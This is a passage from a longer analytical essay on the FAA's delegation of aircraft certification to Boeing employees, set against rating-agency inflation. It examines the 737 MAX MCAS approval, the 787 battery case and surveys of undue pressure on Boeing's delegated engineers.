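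The favours that Efing and Hau measured were small by comparison. Issuers saved about 18 basis points by moving a security from A+ to AA-, so a favour of nine basis points was worth about half a step on the rating scale, far less than the distance between AAA and default. However, the nine basis points don't include any loosening of standards for all customers, which Lynch thought likely.

The agencies' treatment of loan data after about 2005 looks more like indifference than honest error. Some of their staff knew that fraud was common and that lenders had stopped checking incomes, and the firms were profitable enough to hire people to investigate. Failing to do so would count as honest error if they had only been saving money, but managers at S&P and Moody's were tracking market share every month, and a closer look at the loans would have meant smaller AAA tranches and lost deals. S&P's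 delay in updating its mortgage model probably reflects the same indifference.

The clearest cases of knowing inflation are the downgrades that S&P and Moody's delayed to protect their business, because anyone who delays a downgrade for that reason already believes the current rating is too high. The secret departures from published methods are nearly as clear, although an analyst could have departed from a method and still believed the result. The same is true of the upward adjustments to CDO ratings. Their direction and size make it hard to believe that all of them were sincere, but identifying the sincere ones would require knowing what each committee thought when it voted.

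The statistics on company loans can't show whether analysts inflated ratings knowingly or out of indifference. An analyst who knows that a downgrade will cost a client half a million dollars a year may deliberately leave the rating unchanged, or may just ask for another quarter's results before deciding.

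## How the FAA delegates aircraft approval to Boeing employees

Boeing's own employees make many of the FAA's findings about Boeing aircraft, whereas a rating agency was at least a separate company from the banks that paid it. US law allows the FAA to approve a design only if it finds that the design meets the required standards, but the agency may delegate testing, inspection and even the issuing of certificates to a "qualified private person". According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, a company with this authority typically performs the functions for which it would otherwise have gone to the FAA.

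### Three kinds of approval

Besides the type certificate for its design, an aircraft maker needs a production certificate, which covers the factory and its ability to keep building aircraft to that design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly.

The FAA issues type and production certificates itself, though Boeing employees do much of the checking they are based on. But for airworthiness certificates, Boeing employees have both inspected finished aircraft and issued the certificates on the FAA's behalf, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The FAA took this work back for the 737 MAX in November 2019, according to Leeham News' *FAA assumes MAX inspections, won't slow deliveries, agency says* (2019).

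An airworthiness inspection can't catch a bad design, because the inspector only checks whether the aircraft matches its design. The 737 MAX's flight-control flaw was in the design, so the type certificate matters most for the two crashes.

### From individual designees to company units

The federal government has used private individuals to examine aircraft since at least 1927. In the 1940s, the FAA's predecessor set up programmes to appoint individual designees, including designated engineering representatives (DERs), industry experts in a particular field. It later authorized companies to perform limited tasks, such as approving small aircraft in the 1950s and major alterations in the 1960s.

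In October 2005, the FAA replaced these company programmes with a single one, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) gives the reasons for the change. The agency's certification work had grown fivefold in 50 years, and overseeing a company's procedures took less effort than overseeing each designee. Under ODA, a company holds the authorization, and a group of its employees, the ODA unit, acts for the FAA. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009.

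Of the 36 people and organizations that commented on the proposal, 11 supported it and 14 opposed it. GAMA (2005), an association of aircraft manufacturers, called the rule "a win-win situation". Two unions representing FAA staff opposed it. Both sides had something to gain, since manufacturers wanted faster approvals and the unions' members did the work the FAA proposed to delegate. One commenter warned that the FAA would know less about technical details and that safety would eventually suffer. The FAA replied that safety would improve because its staff would have more time for the most critical tasks.

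### The same engineer under two systems

Take an engineer at Boeing who judges whether fuel systems meet the FAA's rules. She could do this work as a DER or, after 2009, as a member of the ODA unit:

| | DER | Unit member under the 2005 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays her | Boeing | Boeing |
| Who appoints her | The FAA, usually for a year | Boeing, using a selection process that the FAA has approved |
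| Who supervises her work for the FAA | An FAA employee with similar expertise | Boeing's ODA managers |
| What the FAA can do if it is dissatisfied | Let her appointment lapse or end it | Press Boeing to remove her, or remove her itself |

The FAA wrote in 2005 that it did not consider unit members to be its appointees. Boeing and others argued that even a temporary FAA review of each member was inconsistent with overseeing the company as a whole. The FAA kept the review for each company until it had shown that it could choose members well. Its later policy normally allowed two years for this, and sometimes less.

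The 2005 rule weakened the FAA's influence over the engineer, but it did not create her dependence on Boeing, which paid her under both systems. If findings became more lenient afterwards, the loss of FAA supervision would explain the change better than Boeing's salaries alone.

*FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, describes a case that shows how much harder it had become to remove a unit member. FAA engineers objected that a member at one manufacturer had approved a fuel system by ignoring part of the rules. The manufacturer disagreed and took nearly a year to suspend him, during which he kept approving data for the FAA. The FAA removed him permanently only after the auditors had visited.

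He may have sincerely read the rules differently. The FAA was also partly at fault for the delay, because it could have removed him sooner. But a designated engineering representative (DER) in the same dispute would have needed the FAA's goodwill to be reappointed. In December 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to resume approving individual unit members and to assign them FAA advisers.

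### A battery requirement on the Boeing 787

The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries can overheat and catch fire, so the FAA required a design that prevented any uncontrolled rise in their temperature or pressure.

To get a design approved, Boeing submits a certification plan that explains how it will show that the design meets each rule. It might propose a test for one rule and a calculation for another. FAA engineers review the plan and can ask for a tougher test. The FAA then decides whether to judge compliance itself or delegate that to the ODA unit.

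Boeing's engineers carry out the tests and analysis and write a report. If the FAA has delegated the finding, a unit member reviews the report and decides whether the design complies. Once the unit members and the FAA have made all their findings, the FAA issues the type certificate. For a delegated finding, it sees the following:

| Stage | What the FAA sees |
| --- | --- |
| Certification plan | The tests and analysis that Boeing proposes |
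| Test or analysis | The raw evidence, but only if FAA staff attend or ask for it |
| Compliance finding | The unit member's conclusion |
| After approval | The raw evidence, if FAA staff inspect Boeing's records |

The regulation *Organization Designation Authorization* (eCFR, 2005) requires Boeing to keep the data behind each finding and lets the FAA inspect them at any time. Even under the older system, the FAA did not have to look at the data. The Office of Inspector General explained in 2011 that the FAA could examine a designated engineering representative's evidence thoroughly, check a few calculations or accept the report without checking it.

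The plan is therefore the FAA's best chance to spot a missing test, but neither the FAA nor Boeing spotted one on the 787. After a battery failed on a Japan Airlines 787 in January 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's unit members and FAA engineers had not discussed key assumptions about overheating. Boeing's safety assessments had missed weaknesses in the design, the FAA had approved the plan, and nobody had run a test to show that the batteries met the requirement.

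Boeing did not pay the FAA's engineers, so their failure to notice the gap is some evidence of honest error. But Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, said another engineer at the agency had warned managers that a battery without a fireproof enclosure could cause a catastrophic fire. After the battery failures, the FAA required a steel box that vented outside the aircraft, as that engineer had proposed.

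Collins's account appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote using evidence from seven whistleblowers. If he is right, a lack of expertise does not fully explain the problem. Boeing did not pay the FAA managers' salaries, but they may have been reluctant to delay the aircraft, or may have honestly thought the box unnecessary.

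The FAA had also missed problems in certification plans before the ODA programme. Its audits of companies with earlier kinds of delegated authority found 45 cases between 2005 and 2008 that suggested the agency had not reviewed the plan carefully. One manufacturer had no evidence that anyone had run critical tests on a new engine part.

### How many people the FAA oversees

In 2015, the FAA had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers, according to the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015). Boeing was the only ODA company with its own FAA office, which had about 40 staff. By 2021 the office had 47 staff, according to Gates's *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (2021). Only 25 of them were engineers or technical project managers, and they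 oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees, or about 60 each.

A small office can oversee many people if it checks a large enough sample of their work. In 2014, one FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 people doing manufacturing work for the agency reviewed only 9 of them, partly because of limited time and travel money. The OIG's statistician recommended reviewing almost 60. If 20 of the 400 were doing poor work, a random sample of 9 would have a 37 percent chance of including at least one of them, compared with 96 percent for a sample of 60.

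The inspections that did take place often turned up little of importance. About half of the 123 problems that FAA audits found at five companies in 2013 and 2014 were minor. One company, for example, had used its marketing name instead of its official name on a technical document.

For the 737 MAX, the FAA initially delegated 32 percent of the certification plans to Boeing's ODA unit. The share reached 87 percent in 2016, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. By February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the aircraft, the agency had delegated all 91 plans, according to Senate Commerce Committee staff, who cite an OIG audit. These included those covering MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

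Delegating more plans over time can be sensible, since the FAA might keep each plan only until its engineers understand the design. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to the Department of Transportation OIG's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. If the FAA delegated those plans because it thought it understood MCAS, it was mistaken.

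The audit also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Extensive delegation was not new. By 2011, designees at one manufacturer were making about 90 percent of the compliance findings for a new aircraft. These percentages don't show how much of the risk the FAA delegated, because a single certification plan can cover the aircraft's most dangerous feature.

### The laws of 2012 and 2018

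In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress told the FAA to assess its certification process. A committee led by an FAA manager and industry trade groups advised the agency to make full use of delegation, although the act did not require it to delegate more. The committee also recommended moving towards a system in which qualified companies could approve their own designs without the FAA or its designees. In 2015 the FAA adopted a plan for "full utilization" of Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) authority.

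The case for more delegation rested partly on the claim that the FAA's workload was growing. *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"* (2019) disputes that claim using historical records of type certificates, and alleges that the report required by the 2012 law gave Congress inaccurate data.

In 2016 the FAA and industry began to measure the ODA programme with a scorecard. One goal was to reduce the share of rule violations found by the FAA rather than by the companies themselves. That share falls if companies look harder for violations, but also if the FAA looks less hard. Suppose a company reports 80 violations and the FAA finds another 20, or 20 percent of the total. If the company reports 120 instead, the FAA's share falls to 14 percent. If the company still reports 80 but the FAA finds only 10, the share falls to 11 percent.

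The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 went further and required the agency to delegate fully every function listed in a company's approved procedures manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that a limit was needed for safety and the public interest. The act became law on 5 October 2018, about 19 months after the FAA had approved the 737 MAX, so it can't explain that approval.

### The argument from expertise

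Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than government inspectors do. Even critics of the FAA's oversight accept that the agency lacks some of the skills it needs. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer and one of the Senate staff's whistleblowers, said that the FAA had struggled to assess how pilots would interact with complex automation. If the agency took back the approval work, it might make more honest mistakes and take much longer to approve an aircraft.

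This is a good argument for using Boeing's engineers, but not for letting Boeing choose and supervise them. The DERs had the same expertise, and the FAA appointed them. The argument for ODA units is that they take less of the FAA's time, leaving more for critical problems. That works only if the FAA can tell which problems are critical, which is harder if its engineers rarely see the underlying data.

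Supporters of delegation can also point to aviation's safety record: according to the FAA, deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in the 20 years before 2018. Delegation did not prevent this improvement, but Boeing had an ODA for less than half of that period, and many of the aircraft in service were older designs. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control probably helped too. The Senate staff note that the FAA approved the 787 and the 737 MAX under its newer approach and later had to ground both. Two aircraft are too few to establish a trend, but they weaken the claim that the safety record vindicates ODA.

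In 2005, the FAA said approvals by delegated companies were as good as its own. It based this claim on its experience with the earlier programmes, which mostly covered small aircraft, alterations and repairs. An airliner is much more complicated, and a mistake in its design can kill far more people.

The FAA, like the rating agencies before 2010, faced little legal risk over a bad certificate. In 1984, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency was not liable for approving a Boeing 707 that did not meet its standards, even though 124 people had died in an accident. The Court held that the FAA had discretion over how closely to review a design. The committee set up in 2012 cited this discretion as a basis for delegating any compliance finding. The Senate staff object that the ruling concerned damages, and that the FAA still has a legal duty to find that a design complies.

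### Who decides a unit member's career

A member of Boeing's ODA unit is supposed to be independent when she acts for the FAA, but Boeing's managers review her performance and decide her pay and promotion. She reports to managers in the unit, and the unit's administrator is also a Boeing employee.

FAA rules require Boeing to protect unit members from interference and conflicting duties and to give them enough authority to do their work. The OIG found that the FAA had no specific guidance on which duties conflict. A former engineer at another manufacturer, GE Aviation, said he had to prepare engines for tests that he also conducted on the FAA's behalf. If an engine failed, he would in effect be reporting a problem with his own work.

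A unit member who disagrees with her managers may also find it hard to tell the FAA. Mike Dostert, an FAA engineer, told the Senate staff that Boeing required its delegated employees to get permission before contacting the agency. By contrast, a DER had an FAA adviser who knew her work and whose opinion affected whether she kept her appointment. Under the 2005 rule, the FAA was less likely to notice if a unit member was too lenient, and she could lose Boeing's approval by being too strict.

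She could please her managers without signing anything she believed to be false, for example by accepting a calculation when she would otherwise have asked for a test. The aircraft would stay on schedule, and the FAA would see a completed finding either way.

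## What the certifiers of the 737 MAX were told and what they missed

In 2011, Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to fit larger engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

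Boeing's unit members made findings about MCAS, and the FAA relied on those findings when it approved the aircraft. Two investigations examined how this happened. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) was written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, who spent two weeks reading Boeing's compliance documents. None of the FAA specialists had worked on approving the aircraft. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff, draws on about 600,000 pages of records.

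### How Boeing rated the danger

To get a system approved, an aircraft maker must rate the severity of each possible failure, and worse failures must be rarer. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous" in some flight conditions, one class below "catastrophic", which generally means losing the aircraft. A hazardous failure may happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. A catastrophic one must be a hundred times rarer, and no single fault may cause it. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

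Boeing reached the required figure by multiplying two probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

The first number is the chance that the aircraft is in an unusual part of its range of speeds and angles, and the second is the chance that the system fails. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the first number came from guidance on choosing flight tests and that using it was not a standard way to show that a system is safe. The calculation also does not show that MCAS was safe in ordinary flight, where a faulty sensor could still activate it, as happened before both crashes.

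Boeing's classification depended on how quickly pilots would react. Under FAA guidance, test pilots often have one second to notice a fault and must wait three more before responding. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. If a pilot took eight seconds, it would move more than two degrees.

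In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee. Boeing recorded this in its internal hazard documents but continued to assume that pilots would respond in four seconds.

It also treated repeated activations as no worse than a single one, because it assumed that pilots would fully undo each one. But if MCAS tilts the stabilizer by two degrees each time and the pilot reverses only one degree, the stabilizer is three degrees out of position after three activations, even though the pilot has responded every time.

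### One sensor

The 737 MAX had two sensors to measure the wings' angle to the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, software that relies on it alone will misfire about that often. Software that compares two sensors and switches itself off when they disagree will misfire only if both go wrong in the same way.

The House Transportation Committee (2020) asserts in a fact sheet that relying on one sensor broke an FAA requirement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought only that MCAS and related features might count as a system for identifying a stall (a sudden loss of lift). If they did, a design that a single failure could set off would not meet FAA guidance. Since specialists from nine countries and the European Union could not settle this, a unit member could have accepted the design in good faith.

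Boeing studied only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor was dead and the other gave false readings. It had already rated that combination as catastrophic before it added MCAS, so it didn't redo the analysis. The analysis left out the failure of a single sensor, which is far more likely than a double failure and which MCAS had made much more dangerous.

The rules for modified aircraft made this gap easy to miss. A manufacturer has to reassess the parts it changes and any parts that those changes affect. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not require Boeing to reassess them, even though they affected MCAS.

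Some people at Boeing noticed the problem anyway. In a statement on its investigation, the House Transportation Committee (2020) describes a unit member who asked by email whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor and was briefly, and wrongly, assured that MCAS was not. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 a unit member raised concerns inside Boeing about false sensor data and repeated MCAS activation. Nobody passed these concerns to the FAA, and no rule specifically required anyone to do so.

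### A stronger system with an old assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, where the force pilots felt on the control column did not build up as smoothly as the rules require. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when approaching a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The letter introducing the Joint Authorities Technical Review describes this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

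Revision D of the MCAS software requirements, in early 2016, extended the system to low speeds. Boeing had assessed the safety of Revision C, and it did not update that assessment for Revision D or for Revision E, which the FAA approved. It had concluded that high speed was the critical case, so adding low speeds needed no new analysis. This was reasonable as a first thought, because a given movement of the stabilizer has more effect at high speed, but it didn't account for what pilots would face if MCAS misfired soon after take-off while a faulty sensor was also setting off other alarms.

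### What reached the FAA

The FAA knew MCAS existed. According to a 2020 timeline by the transportation department's inspector general, which the House Transportation Committee quotes, Boeing presented MCAS in early briefings as a modification to speed trim, an older function that also moves the stabilizer. Boeing said MCAS would activate only under limited conditions, and FAA engineers did not examine it in detail.

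| What people at Boeing knew | What Boeing gave the FAA |
| --- | --- |
| MCAS now worked at low speeds | Certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment that did not describe the change |
| A reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic | A summary of the hazard assessment, without the internal sheets behind it |
| The study of combined failures left out single sensor failures | No copy of the study |
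| A unit member had questioned the single sensor | No report of the question |

The table covers only documents, and some FAA staff may have learned more in briefings, whose contents the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not see. Boeing submitted the hazard information when the aircraft was about to start its official flight tests, too late for the FAA to influence the design.

A separate FAA group decides how much training pilots need to move from one model to another. On 30 March 2016, hours after the leaders of the 737 MAX programme approved the redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked this group to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed. The timing looks bad, although whoever sent the request may not yet have heard about the redesign. Either way, the group lacked facts it needed to decide on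 pilot training.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believes that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabilizer. The paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots use to raise the nose. This judgement was made in hindsight. The team also believes the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been directly involved instead of delegating the work to Boeing's unit members. But it found that FAA engineers could not have learned how MCAS worked from the documents. Keeping the work at the FAA would therefore have helped only if its engineers had asked for the records behind the documents.

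### Assumptions that followed the guidance

The four-second assumption looks like an honest error. The numbers came from the FAA's own guidance, so a certifier who applied it would have made the same mistake whoever was paying. The three-second wait dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it, and a NASA study found that active airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Yet the FAA asked manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

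The 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation OIG also supports honest error as an explanation. CAPA's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021) reports that the audit attributed "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS to limits in the FAA's guidance and processes. AVweb reports that one of these limits was that the guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models.

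The work was also split among many people. Boeing wrote much of its paperwork by revising documents for the previous 737, so its descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several of them. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the system from the safety assessment alone. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them inexperienced new engineers. Even Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the design without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

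A version of MCAS already flew on a military tanker, which gave Boeing's engineers another innocent reason to think the 737 MAX's version needed no special scrutiny. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review said the two versions differed in important ways.

FAA engineers, whom Boeing did not pay, accepted the findings, but this is only weak evidence that the error was honest. They had less information than the members of Boeing's delegated unit, so their mistake largely repeated Boeing's, much as financial regulators had started from the rating agencies' AAA grades.

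Boeing did not always follow the accepted guidance either. Its own instructions for safe design called for engineers to try to eliminate a hazard, or to add protective features and warnings, before relying on the pilot, but with MCAS it relied on the pilot first. When Boeing tested how the aircraft handled with the stabilizer out of position, it allowed three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees a second, or 0.6 degrees. At the speed of MCAS, the stabilizer would have moved 0.81 degrees. The slower rate made the test easier, though the difference is small and 0.2 degrees a second was the normal rate for the pilots' trim switches with the flaps up.

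### What it was worth to avoid new training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX with "Level B" training, which they can complete on a computer. A higher level could have required simulator time, which would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt. In May 2013, Teal listed MCAS among the things that might prevent Boeing from meeting this goal.

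Later that month, Boeing employees met to discuss what to call the system. "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", according to Boeing's record of the issue. Someone summarizing the meeting by email warned that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". The group planned to use the name only inside Boeing and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. They took the plan to a unit member, who agreed.

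Boeing told the House Transportation Committee that it had never hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly told regulators and customers about the system by name and called it "new". The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the existence of MCAS but objects to how Boeing described it. Describing MCAS as part of the speed trim system was technically accurate. No senior Boeing officials attended the meeting.

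Still, the unit member's agreement is the best evidence in the MCAS record that a certifier favored Boeing. An FAA engineer might also have agreed that MCAS belonged to speed trim, but would have had no reason to help Boeing avoid extra scrutiny. The unit member probably skewed what the FAA would be told about the system, but that doesn't establish that any unit member later signed a safety finding they doubted.

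The reason nobody reassessed MCAS after Boeing extended it is less clear. Boeing had a technical argument for not doing so, and the people who relied on it may have believed it. But a new assessment would have taken time and might have led to a redesign or simulator training, so Boeing also had good commercial reasons not to question that argument too closely. Curtis Ewbank, the former Boeing engineer, told Senate Commerce Committee staff that Boeing's "slice and dice" approach to certification kept MCAS from getting proper scrutiny. If he is right, the scattered paperwork resulted partly from Boeing's choices and is weaker evidence of honest error. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing generally presented changes to the FAA one at a time, but it did not conclude that Boeing did so to avoid scrutiny.

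FAA staff, who were not paid by Boeing, missed a chance to ask for a broader assessment. They rightly told Boeing that all the changes from the previous 737, taken together, might require more than Level B training. Boeing answered that there was no precedent for considering the combined effect and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016.

Most of the certifiers probably made an honest error in assuming that pilots would react within four seconds. The failure to reassess the stronger version of MCAS looks more like indifference at Boeing as a company, because several employees had raised the relevant doubts and further checking threatened a commercial goal. It is less clear whether individual unit members were indifferent, since at least one asked about the sensor and got a wrong answer. Unit members also reportedly faced pressure, which could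 explain why they did not go to the FAA.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA could no longer blame Boeing's descriptions for its view of MCAS. FAA staff estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years if Boeing did not change the software, according to Good Morning America. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a runaway stabilizer, but the order did not mention MCAS. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX, and one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019.

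Fifteen crashes in 45 years is an average of one every three years. At that rate, the chance of another crash in the four and a half months after the first would have been about 11 percent. The estimate implied a lower risk at the time because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the eventual fleet. With a tenth of the aircraft flying, the chance would have been about 1 percent. FAA managers could therefore have read the estimate as a reason to change the software soon rather than ground the aircraft at once.

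When the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it calculates the risk until a fix is in place and compares that risk with a guideline. It applied the same guideline whether or not the problem had already killed people. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended cutting the permitted risk after a fatal accident to between 10 and 25 percent of the normal level. Staff who followed the FAA's procedure may have honestly misjudged how much risk was acceptable.

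But the FAA had reason to doubt its numbers. With a tenth of the fleet flying, its estimate would have implied only about a 5 percent chance of a crash in the aircraft's first 17 months of service, and one had just happened. The FAA had also seen pilots fail to follow new instructions. After a Helios Airways accident in 2005, it told 737 crews to put on oxygen masks when a warning horn sounded. An FAA inspector later watched a crew at a major US airline hear the horn and leave their masks off.

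The decision to keep the aircraft flying shows that certifiers can be too lenient even when the manufacturer doesn't pay them. It is weaker evidence that Boeing's unit members made honest errors, because their choice was different from the FAA's. A unit member could have asked for another test at modest cost, while the FAA would have had to ground a new aircraft nationwide and admit that it had approved a dangerous design.

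Apart from who paid the salaries, the FAA depended on Boeing's data to understand MCAS and on Boeing's engineers to change it. The House Transportation Committee went further and described the agency as captured by Boeing. It found that senior FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on other matters, including the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables. The committee inferred the motive, and managers can honestly disagree with their engineers. But in a survey that a contractor drafted in February 2020, 56 percent of employees in the FAA's aircraft certification service said that there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety.

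The FAA responded to the House committee's report by saying that it welcomed the scrutiny and that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. In a separate investigation, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman Roger Wicker, alleged that Boeing's influence continued after both crashes. They concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

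## Pressure on Boeing's delegated employees

At least one of the Boeing employees who make findings for the FAA questioned whether MCAS should depend on a single sensor, but nobody passed the question on to the agency. An employer can discourage employees from raising concerns with the agency or making strict findings without forbidding either, through decisions that look like ordinary management. Most of those decisions can also have an innocent purpose.

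### Influence without an order

When a unit member refuses to approve a finished aircraft, Boeing delivers it late and everyone knows who caused the delay, whereas the consequences of approving one with a missed defect may never appear. The FAA (2025) found that, at some point between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee from outside the ODA unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

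Reporting lines affect whose opinion of an engineer's work matters. The FAA (2020) alleged that between November 2017 and July 2019, employees in two ODA units reported to managers who did not hold approved ODA positions. Such a manager may be responsible for deliveries that a strict finding would delay. Boeing reorganized the management of its unit members in 2021, but the FAA's expert panel found in 2024 that some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor with authority over an engineer's pay was also involved in Boeing's annual audit of the work she did on the FAA's behalf.

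The best-documented example of a double role is Richard Kucera, the former GE Aviation engineer who had to prepare engines for his own tests. He found 20 to 30 discrepancies in a new engine for the Boeing 777X, and GE had to resolve them before it could add the engine to its production approval. He told Senate Commerce Committee staff that his supervisor then threatened to dismiss him for endangering the schedule. GE later put him on a "coaching plan" and warned that it might dismiss him if his performance did not improve. The plan may have reflected real complaints about his work. But the supervisor he complained about was also the lead administrator of GE's ODA unit and should have protected his independence.

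Managers can reassign an employee who makes a strict finding without calling it a punishment. Some unit members told the expert panel that their managers' behaviour had changed and that they had been reassigned without asking to be. The Senate staff describe a more drastic case, that of Martin Bickeboeller, a senior Boeing engineer who oversaw suppliers' compliance on the 787. He reported that some wings lacked the parts listed in the engineering documents, and the FAA later confirmed this. He said that Boeing removed him from the programme before the 787 received its production approval in August 2011, and that such removals happened whenever the delivery schedule clashed with the rules. The staff do not describe him as a unit member, but unit members who heard about his removal could conclude that they too might be reassigned for reporting problems.

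Boeing also chose who acted for the FAA. If it preferred engineers who were easy to work with, findings would become more lenient even if nobody pressed them, much as Moody's could become more lenient by removing analysts whom bankers found difficult. Stars and Stripes reported that the FAA wrote to Boeing in August 2021 that the company's structure strongly influenced how unit members were "appointed, managed, and allowed to perform authorized functions". The statement describes an opportunity for Boeing to favour lenient engineers but doesn't identify a case in which it did.

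Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate staff that after the Lion Air crash, the unit members who had approved MCAS's use of a single sensor also got the job of evaluating the fix. They knew the system well, which is a good reason to choose them, but a thorough evaluation would have required them to criticize their own earlier work.

### What unit members reported

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the 737 MAX. The House Transportation Committee, which obtained the results from a whistleblower, reported that 39 percent of the more than 520 respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure. Four fifths of that group had encountered it more than once. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the committee's investigation, added that 29 percent of all respondents worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure.

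If Boeing invited all of its roughly 1,500 unit members to take the survey, about a third answered, and about 200 reported pressure. People with a complaint may be more likely to answer, so the share of all unit members who faced pressure could have been as low as 14 percent.

Besides pressure from managers, survey respondents cited a high workload, the schedule, and confusion between their work for the FAA and their role as Boeing's technical experts. An overworked certifier makes mistakes no matter who pays her, so some of the reported pressure would lead to honest errors rather than deliberate leniency.

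Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, told the House committee in October 2019 that competitive pressure never took priority over safety and that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. But employees who know how to report it may still not do so if they fear the consequences.

The FAA did its own review between May and July 2021. It interviewed 32 of about 1,400 unit members, and 35 percent of them (11 people) reported problems such as pressure and obstacles to being open with the agency, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. The Bloomberg reporter Alan Levin, in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, wrote that it was unclear how representative the 32 were. If the FAA picked them at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 50 percent,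 or 280 to 700 people. If it sought out people with complaints, the true share could be far lower.

The interviews are better evidence of what the pressure was like. One person told the FAA that design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing", and another said the company expected unit members to be a "rubber stamp". The FAA treated the review as preliminary and planned an anonymous survey of all 1,400 members.

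Boeing's later surveys asked more people. It surveyed about 1,000 unit members in 2019, then commissioned a consultancy called Integrity Lab to survey about the same number in May 2022. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* gives the response rates and results for both:

| Survey | Who took part | Reported pressure or interference | Worried about reporting it |
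| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing, 2016 | Over 520 people | 39% | 29% |
| Boeing, 2019 | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| FAA, 2021 | 32 of about 1,400 | 35% (includes other concerns) | Not given |
| Integrity Lab for Boeing, 2022 | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

The fall from 40.1 to 13.9 percent looks like a great improvement, and differences in who answered probably can't account for all of it. Even if nobody who ignored the 2019 survey had experienced interference, the true share that year would have been 24 percent. For the true share in 2022 to be that high, about half of the people who ignored the 2022 survey would have to have experienced interference, compared with 14 percent of those who answered.

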